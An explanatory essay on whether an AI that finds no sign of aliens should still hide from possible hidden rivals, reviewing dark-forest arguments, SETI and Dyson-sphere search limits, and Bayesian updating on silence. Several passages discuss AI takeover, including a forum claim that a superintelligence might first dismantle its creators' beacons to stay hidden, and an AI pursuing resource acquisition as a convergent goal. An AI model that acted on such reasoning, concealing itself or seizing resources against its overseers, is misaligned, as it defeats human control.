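# Should an empty-looking sky end an AI's fear of hidden rivals?

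## What is dark-forest caution, and why might an AI adopt it?

Dark-forest caution is the policy of avoiding visible expansion or signalling for fear that unseen rivals would attack. The name comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, in which the galaxy is full of civilizations that keep quiet because others destroy those that reveal themselves. People first discussed the idea to explain why astronomers find no sign of other civilizations. Some have since asked whether an advanced AI would reason the same way and stay small and hard to see, even if it could spread across the stars.

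The background puzzle is the Fermi question. According to Scientific American, the physicist Enrico Fermi was dining with colleagues when he suddenly asked, "Where is everybody?" The question has force because crossing the galaxy would take little time compared with the galaxy's age. The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate that self-copying probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in 500,000 years. Going from rim to rim would take about twice that, still a tiny fraction of the universe's 13.8 billion years. A civilization in the galaxy with a modest head start on humanity would have had time to spread throughout it, yet no search has found a confirmed sign of technology beyond Earth. Astronomers call this absence the Great Silence, or silence for short.

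### The premises

Liu's explanation of the silence starts from two axioms. In *The Dark Forest, Prologue*, Liu (2015) has an elderly astrophysicist tell them to a young sociologist, Luo Ji. The first is "Survival is the primary need of civilization." The second is "Civilization continuously grows and expands, but the total matter in the universe remains constant." She says he will also need two concepts, "chains of suspicion" and "the technological explosion", and leaves him to work out what they mean.

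Chenchen Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, describes the chain of suspicion. Civilization A cannot tell whether civilization B is benevolent, whether B thinks A is benevolent, or what B thinks A thinks of B, and so on without end. A friendly message does not help, because a hostile civilization would send the same one.

A technological explosion may also let a weak civilization leap ahead in a short time, so a stronger neighbour has to treat it as a potential time bomb, according to Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism*. An observer a hundred light years away who looks at Earth in 2026 sees it as it was in 1926, and nothing the observer sends can arrive before 2126. By then, Earth will have had two centuries to advance beyond what the observer saw. Liu compares every civilization to an armed hunter creeping through a forest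 at night, who cannot know what else is there and shoots whatever he finds.

### Hiding and striking

The hunter follows two rules, to hide and to shoot first, and they need quite different justifications. Changkun's *Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction with computer-checked proofs, is the most careful attempt to separate them. It shows that Liu's two axioms alone establish neither rule. Two civilizations in a finite universe could both put survival first and still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, or if some power enforced treaties between them. Peace could also hold if defence were much easier than attack, or if messages travelled fast enough for the threat of retaliation to deter attacks. The dark forest follows only if none of these conditions holds.

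Even if they are closed, striking first is only one of two stable outcomes. The other is mutual restraint. Striking is the safer bet only if strikes succeed at least about half the time, or somewhat less often if many civilizations attack regardless. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, gives another reason against striking. A civilization that has found one neighbour can never be sure that it has found them all, and an unseen witness may punish the attacker. Dam proves that, unless every other course is known to be fatal, any case for striking first that assumes nothing about these unseen parties fails if there is an even chance that one of them acts.

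Hiding asks for less. On Changkun's account a civilization does better to hide whenever

(added chance of detection from being visible) × (added chance of extinction once detected) × (loss from extinction) > (gain from being visible) + (cost of hiding).

If some hostile civilizations exist, and if showing oneself makes detection more likely, then a large enough loss on the left-hand side makes hiding the better choice. On the right-hand side, Changkun has in mind the benefits of cooperation and the ongoing burden of concealment. These may well be small for a civilization deciding whether to broadcast a greeting, but they are not obviously small for an AI deciding whether to use the stars, since hiding would mean leaving nearly everything it wants untouched.

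An AI that sees an empty sky has found no one to attack, so only the advice to hide applies to it directly. The advice to strike still matters, because hiding is useful only if someone else follows that advice. The AI has to fear a *hunter*, a hidden rival that attacks others once it finds them. In a galaxy where everyone was hiding in fear and no one was a hunter, it would be safe to reveal oneself, although nobody there could know that.

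### Why an AI would expand, and what might stop it

An AI might want the resources of other stars because they would help it pursue many different goals. An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible and one that wants to keep some population comfortable for as long as possible would both do better with more energy, matter and computers. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of AIs with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate steps. Acquiring resources is among the most general of those steps. An AI doesn't need to desire conquest to seek more resources, but its goal must be large enough that they keep helping. An AI with a small, local goal might finish the job and stop.

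Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an obvious early project for an AI with a large goal is to surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), then do the same around other stars. Such projects are hard to conceal, because energy that does work ends up as waste heat and a star wrapped in collectors would glow in the infrared. The AI would become a *loud civilization*, one whose activity is visible across interstellar or intergalactic distances. AI also makes the Fermi question more pressing. The forum essay *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* points out that it is easier to imagine machines colonizing space rapidly than their living makers doing so, so the absence of machines needs explaining too.

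Such an AI could hold back because it would be only a few years or decades old in a universe where others may have had billions of years to prepare. *Dark Forest Theories*, another forum essay, adds that the worry would not end with age, because even an ancient and powerful civilization cannot be sure that nobody is older and more powerful. The AI cannot go and look for rivals without some risk of revealing itself. It also seems to have far more to lose from being destroyed by a hunter than from waiting, because an AI that expands late still gets a great deal.

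The same fear can also lead an AI to spread instead of hiding. Naudé quotes an argument that colonizing one's neighbourhood is prudent self-defence, since whoever leaves it empty may lose it to somebody else and later be overrun. So whether an AI that wants to survive should hide or spread depends on which rivals exist.

Hiding need not mean staying at home, either. Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* describes a proposal by Sergey Ivliev in which AI-run civilizations send out small "seed" probes as insurance against disaster in their home system. Getting a 10-kilogram probe to one per cent of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly what a large power station produces in half a day. This is a form of *quiet expansion*, which means spreading by small probes or installations that are hard to detect. In Ivliev's proposal, civilizations do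 this to manage risk, not out of fear, but a frightened AI could use the same means.

### Who has made the argument

Naudé is concerned with alien AI as a threat to humanity and does not discuss an AI from Earth that hides. He argues that any advanced civilization we meet will probably be an artificial general intelligence (a machine at least as capable as humans in every area), and that the dark forest gives it a reason to destroy us. In his game, Earth chooses whether to broadcast or stay silent, and a listener decides whether to strike. Silence is the better choice, largely because of the payoffs he assigns. Every outcome except a strike is worth zero to both sides, so a friendly reply brings no benefit and Earth loses nothing by staying silent. Naudé grants that the reasoning may project human motives onto machines, which might prefer to cooperate or to avoid one another.

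Naudé suggests that the absence of any evidence of alien AI may confirm the threat. That would be surprising if true, because most people who look for a danger and find no sign of it feel somewhat safer.

The venture capitalist Albert Wenger applies the idea to machines that share a world. In *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, published on his blog Continuations in 2025, he imagines many artificial superintelligences, machines far beyond human ability. Each might conclude that the others would attack it if it showed its strength, and so might "stay dark", which for Wenger means not accumulating too many resources. He finds this somewhat reassuring, as a kind of mutual deterrence. But Wenger assumes that the rivals exist, while an AI worried about rivals among the stars must first ask whether there are any, which his argument doesn't address.

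Forum writers have used the dark forest to answer an objection about AI takeover. The objection is that if civilizations commonly lost control to their own machines, the galaxy would be dotted with Dyson spheres, and it isn't. *The Dark Planet*, which credits this point to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among others, replies that a superintelligence might make stealth its first step, even dismantling its creators' radio beacons, for fear of much older powers. It also offers another motive, that computing is more efficient in the cold outer reaches of a solar system, but commenters objected that a machine there would have vastly less energy to use. The reply shows at most that takeover is compatible with an empty-looking sky. It doesn't show how likely the hidden powers are, which an AI would need to know to decide what to do.

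*Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior* draws a much stronger conclusion, that aggressive expansion is a losing strategy. It reasons that humans went from primitive computers to the concept of AI in about a century, so in a universe 13.8 billion years old other superintelligences must have arisen, and we see no trace of them because expansion fails. But the century covers only the last stage of the process. Life on Earth needed something like four billion years to reach the computer, and nobody knows how rarely other planets get that far. If almost none do, the sky is silent for a reason unrelated to strategy. The post's four hypotheses for the silence do not include the possibility that nobody is there.

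*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* makes a more cautious argument, that a superintelligence might spare humanity in case unseen observers disapprove of its killing us. The observers need not exist, as long as the AI is sufficiently unsure whether they do. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* even proposes that civilizations deliberately keep quiet so that this uncertainty deters reckless machines. The same reasoning could support hiding, which seems to me the natural form of the argument.

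But the case for caution then depends on how unsure an AI must be, and on whether it is still that unsure after looking at the sky.

### Three possibilities and a rule for weighing them

When an AI sees nobody in the sky, one possibility is that there are no rivals within reach. In that case, caution gives it no protection and keeps it from building what it otherwise could have.

There may instead be hidden rivals, meaning civilizations or AIs within reach that deliberately avoid detection. Caution could then save the AI if some of these rivals are hunters and it can stay hidden from them. The experts in National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?* doubt that hiding explains the whole silence, since every civilization would have to reach the same fearful conclusion.

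Rivals may also expand too fast for anyone to see them coming. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses this case in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, and the economist Robin Hanson has modelled it mathematically. If a civilization spreads at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the first light from its expansion reaches a distant observer ahead of the civilization by only about one per cent of the travel time, so the sky looks empty for nearly all of the wait. Hiding is little use against such a rival, because it is coming anyway, and an AI that has stayed small will meet it with fewer resources.

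How should silence shift belief among these three? The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds compare two hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, and the likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by the other's.

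Suppose a man rings a friend's doorbell and nobody answers. Before ringing, he put the odds that she was at home at 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. She answers nine times in ten when she is at home, so the likelihood of no answer is 0.1 if she is in and 1 if she is out. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of these likelihoods, 0.1, gives new odds of 0.3 to 1, so the probability that she is at home falls to about 23 per cent.

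Now suppose she owes him money and, when she is home, always sits still until he leaves. He will then get no answer whether she is in or out, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1 however long he rings.

Someone who believes in hidden rivals thinks the sky is like the second door. Whether that is right depends on how reliably rivals would hide and how many of them would have to. Even a large drop in the estimated odds may not change the AI's decision. An AI that would hide from a one-in-a-million risk will still hide when its estimate drops from one in ten to one in a thousand. The question is therefore whether silence should lower the AI's estimate of the danger enough to change what it does.

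## What has been searched for, and which rivals would have been seen?

Finding nothing is evidence against a rival only if someone has searched in a way that would have found it. A survey that could detect a Dyson sphere around any nearby star provides good evidence about Dyson spheres but almost none about a refrigerator-sized probe on the Moon. Astronomers have mostly looked for signals and waste heat, and have hardly searched for objects in the solar system.

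### Radio and laser signals

Most radio searches look for narrowband signals, which put all their power into a few hertz. No known natural source is that narrow, so a detection would point to technology. The largest programme, Breakthrough Listen, started in 2015 with $100 million for ten years. As MacMahon and Czech (2026) recount in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, it began with single large dishes in West Virginia and Australia. Since mid-2022 its equipment on the MeerKAT array in South Africa has made about 1.2 million usable pointings, adding some 29,000 new stars a month. The programme's best-known candidate was a tone, drifting in frequency, from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It was the first signal to pass every filter then in use. The team later found similar signals when the telescope was pointing elsewhere, and concluded that the source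 was human.

Astronomers state the sensitivity of these searches as an equivalent isotropic power, the power a transmitter would need to look equally bright if it radiated in every direction. A dish that focuses its beam needs far less. The radar of the former Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico transmitted about a megawatt, but its beam had an equivalent isotropic power of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Breakthrough Listen's survey of 1,327 stars within about 160 light years could detect signals down to roughly 10¹³ watts by the same measure. It would have detected a copy of Arecibo's radar at one of those stars if the radar was transmitting within the survey's frequency range and pointing at Earth at the time.

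Whole-sky surveys cover many more stars but can detect only much stronger transmitters. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) describes a low-frequency radio search that could detect transmitters of at least 1.2 × 10¹⁴ watts at 33 light years and 1.2 × 10¹⁸ watts at 3,300 light years. Roughly 100 million stars lie within the larger distance. The array could not detect a radar like Earth's early-warning radars if it were beyond the outer Solar System.

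Narrowband searches also miss transmitters that spread their power over a wide range of frequencies, as modern communications do. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for such transmitters in images that the Very Large Array in New Mexico took between 2017 and 2026. The stars all lie within about 330 light years, and the images cover 2 to 4 gigahertz. Fifty-one radio sources appeared to coincide with stars, but fifty were natural emitters, such as flare stars, and the other was not at its star's position. Croft concludes that fewer than about 1 in 6,700 stars broadly like the Sun have a steady transmitter brighter than 10⁹ watts per hertz.

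For a typical star in the sample, the limit is 4 × 10⁸ watts per hertz. Earth's combined leakage is about 400 watts per hertz, so a twin of Earth would be a million times too faint to detect. Croft cites an estimate that even a civilization using all the energy available on its planet (Type I on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale) would be a thousand times too faint. A source transmitting at the limit across the whole band and in all directions would need more than four times the power of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

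A civilization trying to reach us would be much easier to detect. Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, argues that it would first use large space telescopes to pick out the few hundred most Earth-like planets nearby, then aim a beam at each. A 60-megawatt transmitter 650 light years away, with a beam just wide enough to cover Earth's orbit, would be ten million times brighter than the faintest source the Very Large Array survey can detect. Nobody at the stars Croft examined seems to be sending such a beam at 2 to 4 gigahertz. A civilization there could be using another frequency, or infrared or visible light, so Zuckerman thinks it is premature to state a numerical limit. He suspects that a century of ordinary stellar spectra already rules out visible laser beacons of this kind, but nobody has done the analysis.

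Timing matters too, since a signal must be passing Earth while somebody is listening. Civiletti (2025), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI*, models the galaxy as a flat disc crossed by expanding shells of radio waves. If a civilization transmits for *L* years, the chance that its shell covers Earth at a given moment is about

0.6 × *L* / 50,000,

where 50,000 light years is the radius of the disc. A century of transmission gives a chance of about 0.1 per cent. If one such civilization arose every year and each transmitted for about 630 years, then in this model at least one signal would be crossing Earth with 99 per cent probability. But the model counts every signal that crosses Earth as a detection, and present receivers are nowhere near that good.

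A civilization can go undetected by radio searches without hiding. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) proposes that the galaxy holds a modest number of civilizations, perhaps 100,000, whose technology stopped advancing not far above our level. They would build no giant structures and run no permanent beacons, and our radio surveys would have found nothing.

### Waste heat

A civilization can switch off its transmitters, but it can't avoid giving off waste heat as infrared light, so a search for that light can detect even a civilization that has no interest in contact.

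The G-HAT survey looked for whole galaxies altered in this way, using data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the sky in infrared. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), no galaxy that WISE could resolve in the search area had more than 85 per cent of its starlight reprocessed. That limit would fall to 50 per cent once astronomers found natural explanations for 50 unusually red galaxies.

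Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, get much further with 19,617 nearby galaxies. They calculate the most waste heat that each galaxy's infrared light could contain, which is typically no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. If a sample of *N* galaxies contains no case of something, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3/*N* of all such galaxies have it. For this sample, that is about 1 in 6,500. Roughly that limit applies to galaxies that turn more than a fifth of a Milky Way's starlight into waste heat at around room temperature.

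For their limit, Huang and colleagues assume that dust and black holes explain the reddest galaxies. This is probably true, but their survey cannot show it. They remove galaxies whose infrared colours suggest a feeding black hole or a burst of star formation, and they grant that a heavily engineered galaxy would have similar colours. They report that putting these galaxies back barely changes the result, but they still calculate the limit as if none of them were a detection.

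Single stars are harder to check. Project Hephaistos looks for Dyson spheres by comparing stars' visible and infrared light. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) covered about 290 million stars. Of those within about 330 light years, at most about 1 in 50,000 could have a sphere that is near room temperature and catches 90 per cent of the star's light. For the whole sample, the limit is much weaker, about 1 in 1,250. *Project Hephaistos II* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about five million stars and found seven candidates, all small red stars (M dwarfs) with more infrared than expected. The excess would fit swarms of collectors that catch roughly 7 to 17 per cent of the star's light.

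Follow-up studies have mostly counted against the candidates. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, matched three of them with radio sources and suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars produced the infrared light. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos III*, found that the stars are quite ordinary and show no sign of the youth that usually goes with a dusty disc. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports strong evidence of background sources for candidates B and C, but no obvious problem with candidate D.

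The James Webb Space Telescope then settled the cases of candidates D and E. *Project Hephaistos IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A swarm at the right temperature would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so it would have appeared as part of the star. WISE blurs together everything within six to twelve arcseconds, so it had merged each star and the galaxy near it into one source.

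Suazo and colleagues had allowed for such coincidences. But they applied the odds only to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer infrared wavelengths, and so expected two or three chance alignments. Some of those stars may have been detected at those wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them supplied the infrared. Applying the same odds to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, since many of those galaxies would be noticeable in visible light, but they consider it possible that background galaxies explain all seven candidates.

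No Dyson sphere has been confirmed, but a real one could easily go unrecognized. A swarm catching a tenth of a star's light would have landed on the same list, and astronomers would have needed the best infrared telescope in existence to tell it from a galaxy. Even a search of 290 million stars covers only about one in 700 of those in the Milky Way.

### Objects in the Solar System

Zuckerman draws his boldest conclusion from the absence of alien probes near Earth. Earth's air has contained oxygen for about two billion years, so for all that time a distant observer with good telescopes could have seen that the planet was alive. Stars drift past one another, and the number that have come within 100 light years of the Sun is

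density of stars × typical relative speed × π × (100 light years)² × time.

By this estimate, about two million old, single stars roughly like the Sun have passed within about 100 light years of Earth in the past two billion years. A civilization at any of them could have noticed Earth and sent a probe here in 10,000 years at one per cent of the speed of light. Zuckerman expects that a curious civilization would have done so and parked the probe in a high Earth orbit, where it could last for ages. We see no such probe, so he infers that no curious, communicative civilization has passed within that distance in that time.

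Zuckerman's inference requires that the civilization want contact, be able to travel, choose Earth orbit over an asteroid or the Moon, and build something that stays in orbit for up to two billion years. We must also be able to tell that the probe isn't there, but nobody has searched thoroughly for a small, dark, silent object in high orbit. Zuckerman exempts civilizations that are indifferent to others or afraid of them, so his argument is weakest against hunters and hiders, the rivals that matter for dark-forest caution.

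He also uses the argument to set a limit for the whole galaxy. The two million stars are about one in 10,000 of the Milky Way's old, single, Sun-like stars, so he puts the number of communicative civilizations at no more than about 10,000. But if there were exactly 10,000, there would be one visit on average, and by chance there would be none about 37 per cent of the time. Even if all his assumptions hold, 95 per cent confidence requires a ceiling nearer 30,000.

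A probe that transmits would be easier to detect, because nearby signals are easy to pick up. When the interstellar object 3I/ATLAS passed through the Solar System, astronomers listened to it for about four hours with FAST, a giant radio dish in China. By the figures in *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026), they would have detected a narrowband transmitter of 0.003 watts. They found none. But the search covered only one object and a limited range of frequencies, and it would have missed a dormant probe that wasn't transmitting.

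### Why the first detection may mislead

Astronomers tend to find extreme cases first. Giant stars are less than one per cent of all stars but about a third of those visible to the naked eye. The first confirmed planets beyond the Solar System orbit a pulsar, the collapsed remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 planets known by December 2025 orbit pulsars. In *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, Kipping (2025) argues that the first civilization we detect will probably also be an extreme case, unusually loud and possibly in a brief, unstable or even final phase.

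His model divides the time of civilizations into loud and quiet periods. A source four times as bright is visible twice as far away, and so throughout eight times the volume. The ratio of loud to quiet detections is therefore about

*η* × (loud brightness / quiet brightness)^(3/2),

where *η* is the share of all civilizations' time that is loud. If that share is one in a million, loud cases still dominate the detections once they are more than 10,000 times brighter than quiet ones. A civilization that lasted 10,000 years and was loud for four days would have to release about one per cent of its lifetime's energy in those four days. Kipping notes that the brightest thing humanity could do is fight a global nuclear war.

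If astronomers found a conspicuous civilization, that would not show that most civilizations are reckless or that being conspicuous is safe, because the quiet ones would be missing from the sample.

The hypothesis also makes silence weaker evidence that civilizations are absent. Suppose every one of Croft's 210,191 stars had a civilization that was loud for a millionth of its life and otherwise too faint to detect. A single look at all of them would catch 0.2 loud civilizations on average, so the most likely result would be to detect none. Kipping has not shown that real civilizations behave like this. But we can infer little about quiet civilizations from a search that finds no loud ones unless we know how often quiet ones become loud.

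### What better searches could add

Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, proposes work that would narrow the options, including more radio and optical searches, studies of the atmospheres of distant planets, further searches for giant structures, and a proper search of the Solar System for artefacts. Crawford emphasises artefacts because they can outlast their makers. If one civilization arose in the galaxy each year and lasted 1,000 years, only about 1,000 would exist now, but some ten billion would have existed over the galaxy's history. A radio search could find only the 1,000, whereas artefacts could come from any of the ten billion.

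His most useful suggestion for detecting civilizations that hide is to look for their dust. Any civilization that works in space makes debris, and starlight pushes the smallest grains out of its planetary system. Micrometre-sized specks of artificial alloy, called Arkhipov particles, would drift between the stars and settle on bodies such as the Moon. Even a civilization trying to hide might be unable to stop them. Crawford and colleagues propose that a cubic metre of lunar soil would be enough to begin setting limits. Finding such grains would show that someone was once active in space, but not that they still exist or are dangerous.

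Studies of distant planets would be harder to interpret. If they found that rich biospheres were common but saw no sign of technology, that might hint at hidden civilizations, but it might equally mean that complex life rarely leads to technology.

An advanced AI could do all of this on a larger scale. Corbet notes that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect a planet like Earth out to about 650 light years. Zuckerman calculates that telescopes spread over 2,000 kilometres could distinguish continents from oceans at the same distance. An AI could also sift tonnes of lunar soil and inspect every sizeable object in the Solar System. Most of this involves only looking, so an AI that had decided to hide could still do much of it.

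No instrument can show a distant place as it is now, because light takes time to reach us. Within the Milky Way this delay matters little. Light from the far edge takes less than 80,000 years to arrive, so if rivals have been arising at a steady rate for five billion years, only about one in 60,000 arose too recently for its first light to have reached us. The delay is much longer for other galaxies. We see the typical galaxy in Huang and colleagues' study as it was some 270 million years ago, and more distant ones as they were billions of years ago. An AI could map these galaxies perfectly and still not know what is there now. This matters most if rivals expand at close to the speed of light, though that case has problems of its own.

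### The chance that each rival would have been noticed

These limits support rough estimates, based on judgement, of the chance that searches so far would have noticed a single rival of each kind if it existed. The estimates for a nearby beacon and a probe could easily be several times too high or too low.

| Rival | Within about 330 light years | At a random place in the Milky Way | Main reason |
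|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy-wide engineering | over 99% | over 99% | The Sun would be in the middle of it. For another nearby galaxy the chance is perhaps 90%, since dust can look similar. |
| One star-scale structure | 50% | under 0.1% | WISE would register a nearly complete sphere nearby, but dust and background galaxies confuse the picture. Searches cover about one star in 700, and the distant ones poorly. |
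| Planet beaming a signal at Earth | 30% | under 1% | The beam would be very bright, but most wavelengths remain unsearched. |
| Planet with leakage like Earth's | under 0.1% | near 0 | It is about a million times too faint for the widest nearby survey. |
| Small dormant probe | 1% if in the Solar System | near 0 | It emits almost nothing, and nobody has searched thoroughly. |
| Deliberate hider | 1% | near 0 | Only a mistake or stray debris would give it away. |

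The more rivals there are, the more likely a search is to notice at least one. If each of a thousand Dyson spheres scattered through the galaxy had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being noticed, the chance of noticing at least one would be about 39 per cent. This calculation requires the chances to be independent, which is a reasonable assumption for structures that nobody is trying to conceal. The assumption may be badly wrong for rivals that are hiding, because a method of concealment that works for one may work for all.

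## Does silence favour hidden rivals over absent ones?

Silence cannot favour hidden rivals over absent ones. If nobody is within reach, the sky is certain to be silent, and no other explanation can make silence more likely. Rivals who hide perfectly make silence equally certain, so it favours neither explanation. If rivals sometimes reveal themselves, silence is less likely, especially if there are many of them, so it favours absence.

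### What silence does to the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI begins with a probability of 0.60 that there are no rivals within reach, 0.30 that there are loud ones and 0.10 that there are perfectly hidden ones. Suppose also that if rivals are loud, astronomers had a 0.05 chance of missing them all. To update on the silence, the AI multiplies each prior by the likelihood of silence under that hypothesis, then divides each product by their sum, 0.715.

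| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of silence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.60 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.84 |
| Loud | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Hidden | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.14 |

Loud rivals lose nearly all their probability, and the other two hypotheses gain it in proportion to their priors. The probability of hidden rivals rises from 10 to 14 per cent, and in that narrow sense Naudé is right that finding no alien AI may confirm the threat. But the probability of absence rises too, so the odds of absence against hidden rivals remain 6 to 1. If the AI had begun with 0.10 for absence and 0.60 for hidden rivals, it would have ended with odds of 6 to 1 in favour of hidden rivals, and silence would not have corrected it.

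The same figures also show what happens to the chance that anybody is there at all. Before looking, the AI gave this 40 per cent. If rivals of some kind exist, the likelihood of silence is

(0.30 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 1) / 0.40 ≈ 0.29,

against 1 if they don't, so the chance that anybody is there falls to 16 per cent. The chance that they are hiding, if they exist, rises from 25 to 87 per cent. An AI should therefore come away thinking that rivals are less likely than it had supposed, but that any there are probably hide.

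In 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, argued that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was a sign of a secret fifth column waiting for its moment. An essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on rationality, argues that a fifth column might indeed wait, but an absence of sabotage is more likely if there is no fifth column. Even if a fifth column were certain to wait, the absence of sabotage would be equally likely with or without one, so it would not be evidence that one existed.

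### When hiding is imperfect

Real rivals might hide well without hiding perfectly. Suppose there are 1,000 civilizations within reach and each has a 0.99 chance of staying hidden, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay hidden is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

The chance of silence would be 0.99 with one such civilization, 0.90 with ten, and 0.37 with a hundred. With a thousand, we should expect about ten slips, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.00004. If the AI replaces the 1 for hidden rivals in the table with 0.00004, the odds against them rise from 6:1 to about 140,000:1.

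A hypothesis isn't refuted just because it made the evidence very unlikely. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A man has two urns, one with 2 per cent white balls and one with 0.0001 per cent. His valet brings him one of them, and he draws a white ball. That was improbable even from the first urn, but it favours the first urn over the second by 20,000 to 1. Similarly, silence counts against a thousand imperfectly hidden rivals because an empty galaxy would have made it certain.

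The 0.99 depends, though, on both whether a civilization ever stops hiding and whether anybody on Earth would notice if it did. Suppose one in a hundred of the 1,000 civilizations stops hiding and builds a single Dyson sphere in the Milky Way. That would be about ten spheres, and searches so far have perhaps a 1 in 2,000 chance of noticing each. The sky would then have about a 99.5 per cent chance of looking silent, so the AI would learn almost nothing from the silence.

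So the argument from numbers is strong only if at least one civilization that breaks cover does something nobody could miss, such as filling the galaxy with its machines. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) uses this point to argue against hidden presence as a universal explanation for the silence. Every old civilization would have to stay undetectable and avoid all large-scale use of resources, and it is simpler to suppose that no old wave of expansion has reached us.

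Hidden rivals would also have to stay hidden for a very long time. If a single civilization has a 1 per cent chance of revealing itself in any given million years, its chance of staying hidden for a billion years is again 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰. An AI with fixed goals might do better, since its policy need not drift as a society's does. The likelihood of silence would then depend on how many rivals are AIs of this kind, which nobody knows.

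### A common reason to hide

Multiplying 0.99 by itself a thousand times assumes that each civilization's success is independent of the others'. Someone who believes in hidden rivals can reply that they all hide for the same reason, so that they succeed or fail together. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, give a formula for this kind of case. If there is a probability *s* that something systematic keeps every civilization out of sight, then

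likelihood of silence = *s* + (1 − *s*) × (likelihood of silence without it).

With a 10 per cent chance of a common cause that works perfectly, the probability that all thousand hiders stay silent is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00004, or about 0.10. The AI's posterior probabilities become 0.96 for absence, 0.024 for loud rivals and 0.016 for hidden ones. Absence is now 60 times as probable as hidden rivals. Silence has raised that ratio by a factor of ten, compared with about 23,000 if there were no chance of a common cause.

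The common cause also keeps the likelihood from falling below 0.10, however many rivals there are and however long astronomers go on finding nothing, because further searches of the same kind would fail for the same reason. So an AI that still worries about a thousand hidden rivals after looking at the sky is worrying almost entirely about rivals hidden by a common cause.

The common cause might be shared reasoning. If the argument for hiding is sound, any sufficiently capable mind might discover it, and an AI convinced by it has some reason to expect that others would be too. But they would have to agree almost without exception. If shared reasoning raised each civilization's chance of staying hidden from 0.99 to 0.999, the chance of complete silence from a thousand of them would still be only 0.37, and the odds against hidden rivals would be about 16 to 1. Changkun's condition for hiding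 also depends on what a civilization gains from being visible and what it loses by hiding, so two civilizations could both apply it correctly and one might hide while the other did not.

Enforcement might work better, since it does not require convincing everyone. Most of the relevant work concerns the zoo hypothesis, the idea that others know about Earth but deliberately stay hidden. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) describes Ronald Bracewell's idea that the first civilization in the galaxy might impose its rules on all later ones. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) tested whether the first civilization's influence could pass down an unbroken chain to the rest. In its simulations, civilizations were too far apart in space and time for this hegemony to truly form. The paper concludes that the zoo hypothesis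 is possible but "soft".

*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) extended the simulations and usually found several separate cultural groups at the start. Adding more civilizations did not merge the groups into one, because a few civilizations always arose at the distant fringes. The groups might later come into contact and settle on one policy, but according to the paper, some would most likely have to impose it on the others by political or military means.

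*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) includes scenarios in which Earth lies within just one civilization's zone of control. Then only that civilization has to hide, and the likelihood of silence goes back up to 0.99. This seems to be the best version of the reply, but it assumes that the civilization controlling our region also blocks our view of everyone outside it.

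None of this gives a probability for the common cause, so 10 per cent is a guess. The odds of hidden rivals rise nearly in proportion to it. At 1 per cent, the odds against them would be about 600 to 1, and at 50 per cent, 12 to 1.

### How likely is an empty galaxy to begin with?

Because silence separates absence from good hiding so poorly, the answer depends heavily on the priors. Most attempts to estimate how many civilizations there are use the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised as a rough guide:

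number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy = stars formed per year × fraction of stars with planets × habitable planets per such star × fraction of those where life arises × fraction of those where intelligence arises × fraction of those that become detectable × years for which they stay detectable.

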